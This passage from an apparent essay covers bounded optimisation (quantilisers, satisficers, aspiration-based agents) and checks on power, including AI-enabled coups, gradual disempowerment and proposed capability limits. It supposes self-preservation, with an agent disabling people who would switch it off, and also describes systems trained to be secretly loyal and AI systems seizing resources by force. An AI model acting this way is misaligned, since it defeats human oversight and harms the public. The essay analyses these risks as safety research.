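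David Manheim, who worked with Garrabrant on the four ways a proxy can fail, thought Karnofsky had misdescribed effective altruism and been too kind to it. In *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal* (2022), he points out that the philosopher William MacAskill's definition of effective altruism has two parts. The first is trying to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. The second is using the findings to improve the world, which doesn't require anyone to maximise.

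Manheim also thought that maximising had already done harm by pushing people into a few prestigious careers, discouraging those who could only give a little, and leaving even the favoured causes short of designers, writers and historians. He wants people to treat doing good more like exercise, which most people think is worthwhile but hardly anyone tries to maximise. He claims more generally that moderate pressure towards a poorly understood goal usually helps a lot, while further pressure helps less and less and may eventually do harm.

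Both rely on people caring about other things too. An AI system might learn a similar mixture of values from human writing, but instructing a machine to do the most good would not automatically produce that mixture.

### Why employers use weak incentives

Economists had already found a case for holding back that doesn't depend on modesty. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. They answered that most jobs include several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest.

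A teacher might be happy to put ten hours a week into a class and not mind how she divides them between exam practice and discussion. Her pupils need both, so we can measure the value of her work as the hours of practice multiplied by the hours of discussion. On a fixed salary, she has no reason to refuse the head's request for five hours of each, which gives a value of 5 × 5 = 25. Now the school adds a bonus for exam marks. However small the bonus is, an hour of practice now pays better than an hour of discussion, so she switches entirely to practice. Even if the bonus persuades her to work twelve hours, the value is 12 × 0 = 0, so the school does best by offering no bonus.

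Real teachers get tired of exam practice and care about discussion, so a small bonus may do some good. The better the school can measure discussion, the stronger the incentives it can safely use. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, so that strong rewards for the first don't distort the second.

This is the same competition for resources as in the recommendation site that sacrificed community well-being for watch time, but the remedy is different. The school weakens the teacher's reason to care about the measure rather than improving the measure itself.

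That works because the teacher has other reasons to do her job. If an AI system's only goal is its score, weakening the reward has no effect, because the same action still scores highest after every score is divided by ten. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from how the model behaved at the start of training. The size of the reward then matters, because training balances it against the penalty.

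### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimisation without knowing what the score leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her *quantiliser*, which chooses in four steps:

1. Start with a *base distribution*, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
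2. Rank the actions by how well they are expected to score.
3. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and discard the rest.
4. Choose at random from those that remain, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the quantiliser simply imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *h*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. Discarding actions leaves the quantiliser with a fraction *q* of the probability, so it scales up what remains by 1/*q*. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If *P*(*a*) is the new probability and *c* is the expected harm of an ordinary action, then:

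Σ *P*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *h*(*a*) = *c*/*q*

Suppose a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1, and one ordinary action in a thousand causes one, so *c* = 0.001. With *q* = 1%, the expected harm is at most 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1, or a 10% chance of catastrophe. In the worst case, the catastrophic actions all have the highest scores. Out of a million equally likely actions, the quantiliser then keeps 10,000, of which 1,000 are catastrophic. In this case, a maximiser would always pick a catastrophic action. With *q* = 10% the limit is 1%, and with *q* = 0.1% it is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

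A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is too high, so ordinary actions would need to be far safer than this before anyone could rely on the method. Its advantage is that the limit applies to every kind of harm, including kinds the designers haven't thought of. MIRI also reports Taylor's proof that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. In MIRI's example, a system trying to cut cancer rates could do so by giving people some other fatal illness first. Hardly any doctor would do that, so a quantiliser is unlikely to do it either, even if the designers forgot to forbid it.

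The guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains that people can leave some failures out of the score, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. For example, many drivers speed. If the score rewards early arrival and ignores speeding, the best 1% of ordinary journeys will mostly involve speeding, so the quantiliser will usually speed too.

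Repetition also weakens the guarantee. One sell order from a trader may be ordinary, but ten thousand in a row could crash the market. If a quantiliser with *q* = 1% makes two separate choices, a particular pair of actions can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as before. With *c* = 0.001 for the pair, the limit on expected harm is 10, which is useless when the worst possible harm is 1. The designers could have the system choose a whole plan at once, but that makes the search much bigger. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a partial solution by extending the method to repeated decisions, assuming that the harms from different rounds are independent, and shows that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The market crash would break that assumption, because each order does harm only in combination with the others.

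A quantiliser is also of little use for tasks that ordinary behaviour almost never achieves. The best 1% of what a cancer researcher might do tomorrow will not cure cancer. In Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, *q* = 1% is fewer than seven bits. Reducing *q* to one in a million would raise that to about twenty bits, but also multiply the limit on harm by ten thousand.

It also isn't clear how to build a quantiliser from a modern language model. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI called training one an open problem.

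### Would a satisficer build a maximiser?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argues that satisficing might not last in an agent that can rewrite itself. A satisficer only needs its expected score to reach a certain level. Turning itself into a maximiser is often an easy way to reach that level, since a maximiser will do at least as well by the same score. The agent needn't prefer this method to others, but it has no reason to avoid it. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers have very carefully ruled out this change.

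Armstrong added a commenter's example to his argument. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. She is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expected prize is (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is not enough. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for ten, and her expected prize is (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9. She therefore has to become a maximiser to reach her target.

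This depends on how one defines a satisficer. If Sally could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would not need to change, although in this game she would then behave like a maximiser anyway. Another commenter suggested scoring an outcome as 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and as 0 otherwise. An agent with that goal would avoid becoming a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would make too many. Armstrong replied that this agent is just a maximiser with a bounded score. He notes in his essay that such an agent might count its paperclips obsessively, to be ever more certain that it had enough.

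Several commenters thought the more basic problem was indifference. A satisficer has no preference among options that are good enough, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties, which the usual definition doesn't specify. One good-enough option may be to build a helper that keeps gathering resources without limit, even after the satisficer has what it wanted. A modest goal can also lead to conflict. If an agent wants a fixed number of paperclips and expects people to switch it off, disabling those people may be the surest way to get the paperclips.

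Taylor's method offers a partial answer. Building a maximiser is a good way to reach a target, but a quantiliser will rarely do it if people rarely do. MIRI made this argument in 2015, when handing a task to a powerful optimiser would have been bizarre. People now give long tasks to AI agents every day, so delegation would no longer be rare in a base distribution drawn from current office work.

### Hitting a target

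*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, tries to do without a utility function. The project is based on serious doubts about designers' assumption that some function exists which an AI system could safely maximise. Its agents instead receive an *aspiration*, such as a range within which some quantity should fall on average, so they can miss by getting too much as well as too little.

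Suppose the aspiration is an average of ten units, and the agent has one plan that would yield sixteen and another that would yield four. It can toss a coin to choose between them, since (16 + 4) ÷ 2 = 10. After each step, it adjusts the aspiration for the next step to match what it still needs. There are usually many ways to hit the target, and the agent chooses among them using separate safety criteria, for example by favouring plans that have predictable results or change the surroundings little.

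The project's members don't recommend satisficers or quantilisers, because they want the agent to choose its plan by explicit safety criteria rather than by chance. This deals with the tie-breaking problem but brings back an older one, because whoever writes the criteria can leave things out. An agent that pushed hard to minimise its side effects would also still be maximising something. The design is safest when the agent only uses the criteria to choose among plans that are all fairly harmless already.

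Researchers have also tried a form of satisficing in language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes SITAlign, a method that maximises one quality of a model's answers, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a minimum. It works at *inference time*, when the model is writing its answer, so the model doesn't need retraining. At each step, it takes the ten most likely next words or word fragments, estimates how an answer continuing from each would score on every quality, and adjusts their probabilities accordingly. It gives a quality more weight when the answer risks falling below the minimum for that quality.

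The researchers first checked whether "harmless enough" was a sensible idea. They had a small model write 20 answers to each test question and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so the researchers saw little need to raise scores much further. In the main test, SITAlign met its minimum for harmlessness and had a 22.3% margin on helpfulness over a method that maximises a weighted mixture of qualities. The other method did better on harmlessness. Raising the minimum made SITAlign's answers less helpful, and beyond a certain point it barely improved their harmlessness.

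*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether this approach reduces over-optimisation. The minimums alone may not do so, because the system still maximises helpfulness and ignores any quality without a minimum. Two other features may help more. The system considers only words the model was already likely to use, and it is penalised for departing from the model's usual behaviour. Both features resemble Taylor's base distribution. Experiments that give language models explicitly bounded goals test the idea more directly.

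### Is "less optimised" just worse?

If an outcome is good, more of it would seem to be better, so choosing to optimise less looks like choosing to do worse. Aaron Scher argued to Manheim that opportunities to do good vary enormously, and that funding one charity in the 99th percentile probably does more good than funding two in the 90th. He added that only people who try to find the very best will find it, and that he could not see how pandemics or malaria would be beaten by people who approach them the way they approach exercise.

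Manheim agreed that searching is worthwhile and asked how much of it to do. He thought spending 1% of the movement's money on looking for better causes was obviously right, 10% was defensible, and half was unreasonable, now that researchers had examined thousands of options. His argument addresses how much to spend on searching, but it doesn't explain why one might refuse a higher score that takes no extra resources.

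This is because the optimiser has access only to the score. The table uses the earlier model of a noisy measure, with a million options and either normal errors or faulty records. It compares taking the top score with choosing at random from a top group, as a quantiliser does.

| How the optimiser chooses | Expected goal, normal errors | Expected goal, one option in 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all options | 0.0 | 0.0 |
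| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| The highest score | 3.4 | 0.0 |

With normal errors, the objection is right, because choosing from the top 1% gives up about 45% of the maximiser's gain for no benefit. With the fault, the maximiser gains nothing, while choosing from the top 1% still gains nearly as much as before. Someone who doesn't know which situation they are in might reasonably accept 1.7 or 1.9 instead of gambling on 3.4 or nothing.

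Scher's case for maximising is therefore strongest where the differences in value between good opportunities are much larger than the errors in measuring them. That may be true of well-studied health charities, since researchers can count deaths from malaria. It is much less certain for projects whose estimated value depends on a long chain of guesses, because the highest estimate may contain the largest mistake. People looking for the best charity can also check their choice again before they spend the money, and moderation is most useful where nobody will have that chance.

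Settling for enough still puts whoever does it at a disadvantage. A fund manager who settles for the top 1% will lose clients to a rival who takes the highest score, at least until the records turn out to be faulty. Moderation also can't fix a goal that is bad in itself, such as that of a satisficing ruler who would be content to imprison 90% of the opposition.

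## Checks and balances: when power depends on other people

Satisficing and quantilising restrain an agent from within, so they help only if someone has managed to build or educate the agent that way. Political writers such as Popper have usually looked for restraint in other people's ability to refuse, correct or stop a bad ruler.

### Designing for knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave. He did not think most people are knaves, so he found it odd that the maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact". He explained this by saying that people behave worse in groups. Someone who cheats on behalf of his party keeps the approval of his own side, and soon learns to ignore what opponents say about him. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest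 sways just over half the members, the whole body acts as if everyone in it were selfish.

James Madison applied the same assumption to officials in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He thought elections were the main control on a government but were not enough. He also wanted each branch to have the means to resist the others and a selfish motive for doing so, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". For example, a senator who enjoys being important will defend the Senate's powers against the president.

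This arrangement can work with bad officials as long as they remain rivals. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that American politicians soon became more loyal to their parties than to their branches. When one party holds both the presidency and Congress, much of the rivalry Madison relied on disappears.

In an 1887 letter to the historian Mandell Creighton, Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely. They were arguing about how to judge past popes. Creighton was inclined to give them the benefit of the doubt, while Acton thought that any presumption should be against people who held power, and should grow stronger with their power. On this view, a goal we would trust a parish councillor to pursue needs much closer inspection when a pope adopts it.

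### How other people restrain a ruler

A veto lets one party block a change that another wants. Vetoes favour whatever already exists, so they stop good reforms as well as bad ones. Rivals, such as an opposition party or a competing newspaper, provide a different check because they have a reason to look for a ruler's mistakes, including ones the ruler doesn't know about.

People can also restrain power by leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), compared leaving an organisation with staying and complaining. Around three million people left East Germany before 1961, which hurt the government enough that it built the Berlin Wall. Exit restrained that government only until it could close the border, and it would not restrain an optimiser that could reach people wherever they went.

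Even a ruler who controls parliament, the newspapers and the border will eventually die. Successors often want different things, and officials who feared the old ruler may not fear the new one. An AI system doesn't age, and its operators can copy it, so its goals could outlast any human reign.

The need for helpers seems to be the hardest check to remove. Hume observed in another essay that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion". When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. But this check can fail too. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, a court later sent him to prison, and other soldiers carried out the order.

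### What happens when a leader dies

If checks work as these writers expected, a ruler's personal qualities should matter less in countries with checks. This is hard to test because countries often change leaders for reasons related to how the country is doing. For example, a recession may bring down a government, so a recovery under the next one is weak evidence that the new leader caused it.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found a way round this in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They looked at leaders who died in office from illness or accidents after the Second World War, since the timing of these deaths was unlikely to depend on the economy. They had enough data on economic growth to use 57 deaths. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

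They couldn't simply average these changes, because some leaders are better than their successors and others worse, so the gains and losses might cancel out. They asked instead whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. If a country's growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation σ, and each period lasts *T* years, chance alone gives the difference between the two averages a variance of 2σ² ÷ *T*. In simplified form, the test statistic is therefore:

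*J* = average over all deaths of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ² ÷ *T*)

If leaders make no difference, *J* should be close to 1. In a country where σ is 4 percentage points, for example, five-year averages will typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance, so a change of that size after a leader's death would not be evidence that the leader mattered.

Jones and Olken found changes larger than chance would explain. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is a lot for one person. They found a strong effect among autocrats but could detect none in democracies. Mozambique's economy, for instance, had been shrinking under Samora Machel and began to grow after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

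This is some of the best evidence that constraints make a country less dependent on its ruler's values and abilities. But nobody assigned countries to autocracy at random, and failing to detect an effect among the democracies doesn't prove there is none. Growth is also only one of the things people care about. Constraints that limit the damage a bad leader can do may also limit what an excellent one can achieve.

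### Does power change people?

Acton was also making a claim about character, and psychologists have tried to test it. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), suggested that power's effect depends on the person. They first measured how important being caring, fair and generous was to people. In their laboratory experiment, about a hundred students wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each then decided how many points, up to ten, to take from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a prize, but the pool might run out if people took too many.

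Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, regardless of how much they cared about being moral. Among students who recalled feeling powerful, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern. On this evidence, power makes people act more on what they already care about.

However, the experiment measured the effect of remembering power, and gave the students no actual power. Rachel Sturm and John Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power* (2015), criticised this method, partly because participants may guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Antonakis and colleagues gave people actual control over money. Leaders decided what they and their followers would be paid, and could increase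 their own earnings by reducing the group's total. Leaders with more followers and more discretion abused their position more. Honest leaders took less at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

That result is closer to Acton's view than to DeCelles's, but I would give it more weight if more than an afternoon's earnings had been at stake. No experiment can test how someone would behave with unchecked control of a country for twenty years.

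Power may also attract people who are unusually honest or dishonest. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang, in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), asked students in Bangalore to roll a die repeatedly and report their scores, paying them more for higher totals. Students who reported suspiciously high totals were more likely to want government jobs. But *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), by Sebastian Barfort and colleagues, found that in Denmark the more honest students preferred the public sector. Perhaps people who want to steal avoid jobs where they expect to be caught. If so, checks affect who seeks power as well as what they do with it.

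Even if power changed nobody and attracted ordinary people, there would still be a case for checks, because a goal like the mayor's becomes dangerous without them.

### Coups without soldiers

AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by Forethought, examines the risk that small groups could use AI systems to seize power. In such a coup, the systems may be doing exactly what the group wants.

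They describe three ways AI could help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal, and those systems might pass on that loyalty as they helped build their successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning, persuasion and hacking. These advantages could lead to a military coup, but a leader could also use them to dismantle a democracy step by step.

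Their proposed remedies resemble Madison's. AI companies should make their systems refuse to help with coups, inspect them for hidden loyalties, and let several independent parties see how the most capable ones are used. Governments should require the same safeguards, particularly for military systems, so that no single official can command them all.

Anthropic makes a related argument in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Seizing power illegitimately has traditionally needed "many hands", such as soldiers, officials and employees, and replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of these hands and refuse to help, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is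 legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it fairly, can still be held to account by courts and elections, and are acting openly.

Replacing soldiers with copies of one AI model could make a coup easier, because the copies may all make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each with a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the officers are replaced with 100 copies of a model that has a 5% chance of refusing, and every copy decides alike, the chance that all obey is 95%.

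Real officers' decisions aren't independent either, since officers watch one another and one refusal may spread or fizzle out. Correlated decisions among copies of a model could also work in the public's favour, because if the model reliably refused, every copy would refuse at once. But whoever could retrain the model would need to change only that model, rather than persuade many officers.

### Losing leverage without a coup

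Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose these checks even if nobody tried to take them away. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. A state that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and workers can strike. As AI systems do more of the work, institutions have less reason to take account of people, and people have fewer ways to object.

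Each loss could make the others worse. Companies that no longer need many employees might lobby for laws that suit them, and a government funded mainly by those companies might pass them. At every step, the person handing work to an AI system could be making a sensible decision. A firm that kept its human accountants out of principle would have higher costs than its competitors and might go out of business.

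Oil-funded countries are an imperfect comparison. Some of their governments can ignore the public because they don't rely on its taxes, but Norway became a stable democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. That suggests institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. It is less clear that they could if governments also stopped needing people as soldiers and officials.

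Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk that human values could keep their influence even if human labour becomes uncompetitive at nearly everything, as he expects it eventually will. When you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard's labour serves your values. AI systems could similarly earn money for people and defend them. This would preserve human influence only if the systems' owners could still control them. Rulers who relied on slave soldiers sometimes lost control of them, as in Egypt, where slave soldiers called Mamluks took over the country in 1250.

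### Would several AI systems check one another?

One response is to divide power among many AI systems with different goals, so that none can do what it likes. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks people have paid too much attention to whether future machines will share their values. If you had to emigrate, he says, you would look for a country where you could prosper and the law would protect you from robbery, rather than choose one by surveying its inhabitants' values. Hanson hopes that machines would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that taking human property would weaken rules they also relied on.

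This is a good reason to want capable AI systems to live under the same law as people. However, the powerful have often respected one another's rights while ignoring everyone else's. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled for the Cherokee side against Georgia. Six years later the US army drove most of the Cherokee off their land anyway, and American property law continued unchanged. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest while machines still need people, or can't easily tell humans apart from the other parties whose rights they want to protect.

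Dividing power could reduce the temptation to seize it. Suppose a lone AI system would get 2% of the world's resources by cooperating with people, and has a 50% chance of taking everything by force. If it cares only about its average share, it will try force, which gives it 50% on average. If it needs 99 equal allies for the same attempt, its average share falls to 0.5%, and it does better by cooperating. This protection disappears if one system can succeed alone, or if the allies can agree on a use of the resources that suits them all.

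Carlsmith doubts that a *multipolar* world, in which several agents with different values share power, is any better for you if none of them shares your values. Instead of a universe full of paperclips, you might get one full of paperclips, staples and drawing pins. He hasn't yet found a convincing account of why a balance of power would help, though many people feel that it should. Having more agents may make it more likely that one of them shares your values, but if value fragility is true, the match would have to be extremely close.

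Carlsmith considers two other possible explanations. Competition might stop agents from pursuing the last few per cent of what they want, where extreme optimisation would do the most damage. Or agents that constantly have to contend with each other might produce something healthier than any of them would build alone. He finds neither persuasive as it stands, because an agent with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has, and nothing guarantees that the agents' interaction will produce an outcome you like. Yudkowsky has also argued that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably bargain until they behaved like a single agent.

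An outsider's safety among ten powerful agents depends largely on how they share control. If they divide up the world and each does what it likes with its tenth, the outsider may get nothing from any of them. If each can instead veto changes to the whole, the world stays roughly as it is until all ten agree on something else. An outsider who can live with the present world is then much safer, although the agents don't care about them. A human tenant might survive for centuries on land that ten machines couldn't agree how to use, but the veto would no longer protect the tenant if all ten came to prefer a data centre there.

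### Does competition favour the worst values?

A balance of power also has to last. Carlsmith worries that whenever it's possible to gain power by giving up something good, those who do so become more likely to win. Holding on to leisure, compassion or time for reflection could therefore be a competitive disadvantage.

Some of this loss would leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else, but neither wants to disarm first. In a race to colonise space, everyone might use up resources to go faster even though they would all prefer to slow down. Binding agreements could solve such problems in principle, because every party would gain from them.

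Carlsmith considers the harder case to be when good values are themselves a disadvantage. The usual reassurance is that decent agents can copy whatever works. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how it finally spends them. But suppose a competitor wants only to spread and consume as fast as possible. This "locust" might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The utilitarian can't copy that strategy without destroying what it wanted the galaxy for, and it can't negotiate an end to the burning because the locust wants to burn things.

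Small advantages add up if the competition goes on for long enough. A group that starts with a thousandth of its rivals' resources, but grows 1% faster in each round, will catch up after about 700 rounds. This assumes that its rivals can't defend what they have. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose around 20% of the future's value. Both figures are guesses, because the argument depends heavily on military facts that nobody knows.

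Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least when it involves locust-like values, despite the risks. Someone would have to enforce that restraint, and an enforcer strong enough to police every competitor would itself need checks on its power.

### Control for whom?

Better alignment could make checks on people more necessary, even if it seems to make checks on AI less so. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task. A badly aligned AGI could itself take over, while one that does what its operators want could let them take over. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long, complicated plan with a system that ignores instructions.

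Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this trade-off is real in practice, because the techniques that make a model safe can also be used by people with other aims. Training a model on feedback makes it follow its trainers' preferences, whatever those are. Users can sometimes talk a model out of its safeguards, and anyone who obtains the model itself can often remove them with a little more training. In principle, a system could avoid the trade-off by serving everyone whose interests matter, since there would then be nobody left for it to harm on others' behalf. A system might also be aligned well enough not to seize power but not precisely enough to carry out a tyrant's plans.

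Even *corrigible* systems, which accept correction and shutdown, can be misused, since people who can correct a system can also redirect it. A system that resisted every change would be harder to misuse, but nobody could fix its mistakes. Someone choosing between the two designs has to decide whether to worry more about the system's errors or its owner's intentions.

Refusing is different from resisting, however. A soldier can refuse to fire and then submit to arrest. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse to take part in what it considers wrong but should not deceive its overseers or sabotage their attempts to correct it. The overseers could still retrain it until it stops refusing. To guard against this, a company could require several people with different loyalties to approve any such change and let outsiders inspect the result, so that the machine's good conduct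 would depend on an ordinary human check.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also find that social measures involve fewer trade-offs than technical ones. Slowing a race between companies, making them liable for harm and having independent experts assess their systems would probably reduce the danger from both misaligned machines and malicious people. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download is harder to judge, because it prevents a few companies from monopolising the technology and helps independent researchers, but also gives the technology to people who would misuse it.

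### Limiting power instead of perfecting values

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their main reason, quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

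This approach follows the main point of the political tradition, that good values are not enough reason to give anyone unlimited power. It is also a version of robustness to relative scale, since it is meant to stop AI systems from outgrowing the people who check them.

Such a limit needs a measure. OpenAI favours *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If *L* is the model's average loss, meaning the average of −ln *p* where *p* is the probability it gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, then:

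perplexity = e^*L*

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold is meant to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI has not named a figure or decided who would check that companies comply and what would happen to one that didn't.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that loss describes a model after *pretraining*, when it has learned to predict text, so it misses whatever the model later gains from reinforcement learning.

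A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

Companies could also game the measure by changing how they train, so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's concern that companies held at a limit might use the time to find better ways to train.

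These are all familiar ways for a proxy to fail once somebody has a reason to game it. Kaplan proposes tracking not only loss but also how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. That would make a limit harder to game, although companies would still have to agree on what to do when the measures conflicted.

Anthropic has meanwhile tried to control the speed of development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that two weeks is short, but Reece thinks the wait could still prevent a runaway loop in which each model immediately starts building the next.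 A delay gives people time to notice mistakes, which Wiener's bottle manufacturer lacked, but it doesn't limit how powerful the models eventually become.

Neither proposal settles who would control the permitted systems. A government with ten thousand copies of a model just below the limit could still use them to replace its civil servants and police. OpenAI has said elsewhere that a future with widely distributed power is safer, and Altman and Brockman credit competition with helping to keep power from concentrating. But competition also tempts each company to move before the others, which is why Altman and Brockman want rules that apply to everyone. Rival companies would at least have a selfish motive to catch one another breaking those rules, as Madison would have wanted, but they have no right to inspect each other's data centres.

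## Reforms that succeeded on a small scale and failed on a large one

People often cite reforms that did well in a small trial and badly across a whole country as evidence that checks on rulers are needed even for well-meant schemes. These examples mix two senses of scale. A reform may cover more people, as when a programme spreads from ten schools to a thousand, or the people behind it may push harder against others who are less able to refuse. Wider coverage can spoil a reform even if everyone affected remains free to criticise it, so only the second kind of scale bears directly on whether an acceptable aim becomes dangerous in more powerful hands.

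### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

In 1985 Tennessee began an experiment called STAR to test whether young children learn more in smaller classes. Researchers randomly assigned about 11,600 pupils, and their teachers, to small classes of 13 to 17, ordinary classes of 22 to 25, or ordinary classes with a teacher's aide. Krueger (1997), in *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, found that scores rose by about 4 percentile points in a pupil's first year in a small class, and by about one more point in each later year. Minority pupils and those on free lunches gained more than others. Aides made little difference.

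California adopted the idea in 1996. It cut classes in kindergarten through third grade from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of over a billion dollars a year. This created 25,000 new teaching posts in two years. The usual supply of teachers was enough for a trial in 79 schools but not for a whole state hiring at once. Schools gave many of the posts to people who had never taught or were not fully certified, and some experienced teachers left poor districts for new jobs in richer ones.

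In *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) estimated that cutting class sizes by ten pupils raised a school's average scores by 0.10 standard deviations in maths and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience lowered scores by 0.10 in maths and 0.07 in reading, enough to offset the gain from the smaller class.

First-year teachers made up only about 12% of the staff in the grades studied in 1997, and about 6% by 2001. If the reform caused that whole difference, it lowered the average pupil's maths score by only 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006 standard deviations, far less than the gain from smaller classes. But the losses were uneven. *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, an earlier version of the study by Jepsen and Rivkin, found that worse teaching partly or even fully cancelled the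 benefit in schools with mostly Black pupils. PPIC, a Californian research institute, reported that maths scores in such schools fell by nearly 15% in Los Angeles but rose by nearly 15% in five other large districts.

California's reform did some good, but less than the experiment had led people to expect, and the children who most needed help benefited least. The cause was a shortage of experienced teachers, which consultation could not have fixed.

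### One contract, two employers

Kenya's education ministry wanted to hire teachers on short contracts, which cost much less than civil service posts. A school could also let a contract teacher go if the pupils learned nothing. Trials in Kenya and India had found that such teachers raised test scores.

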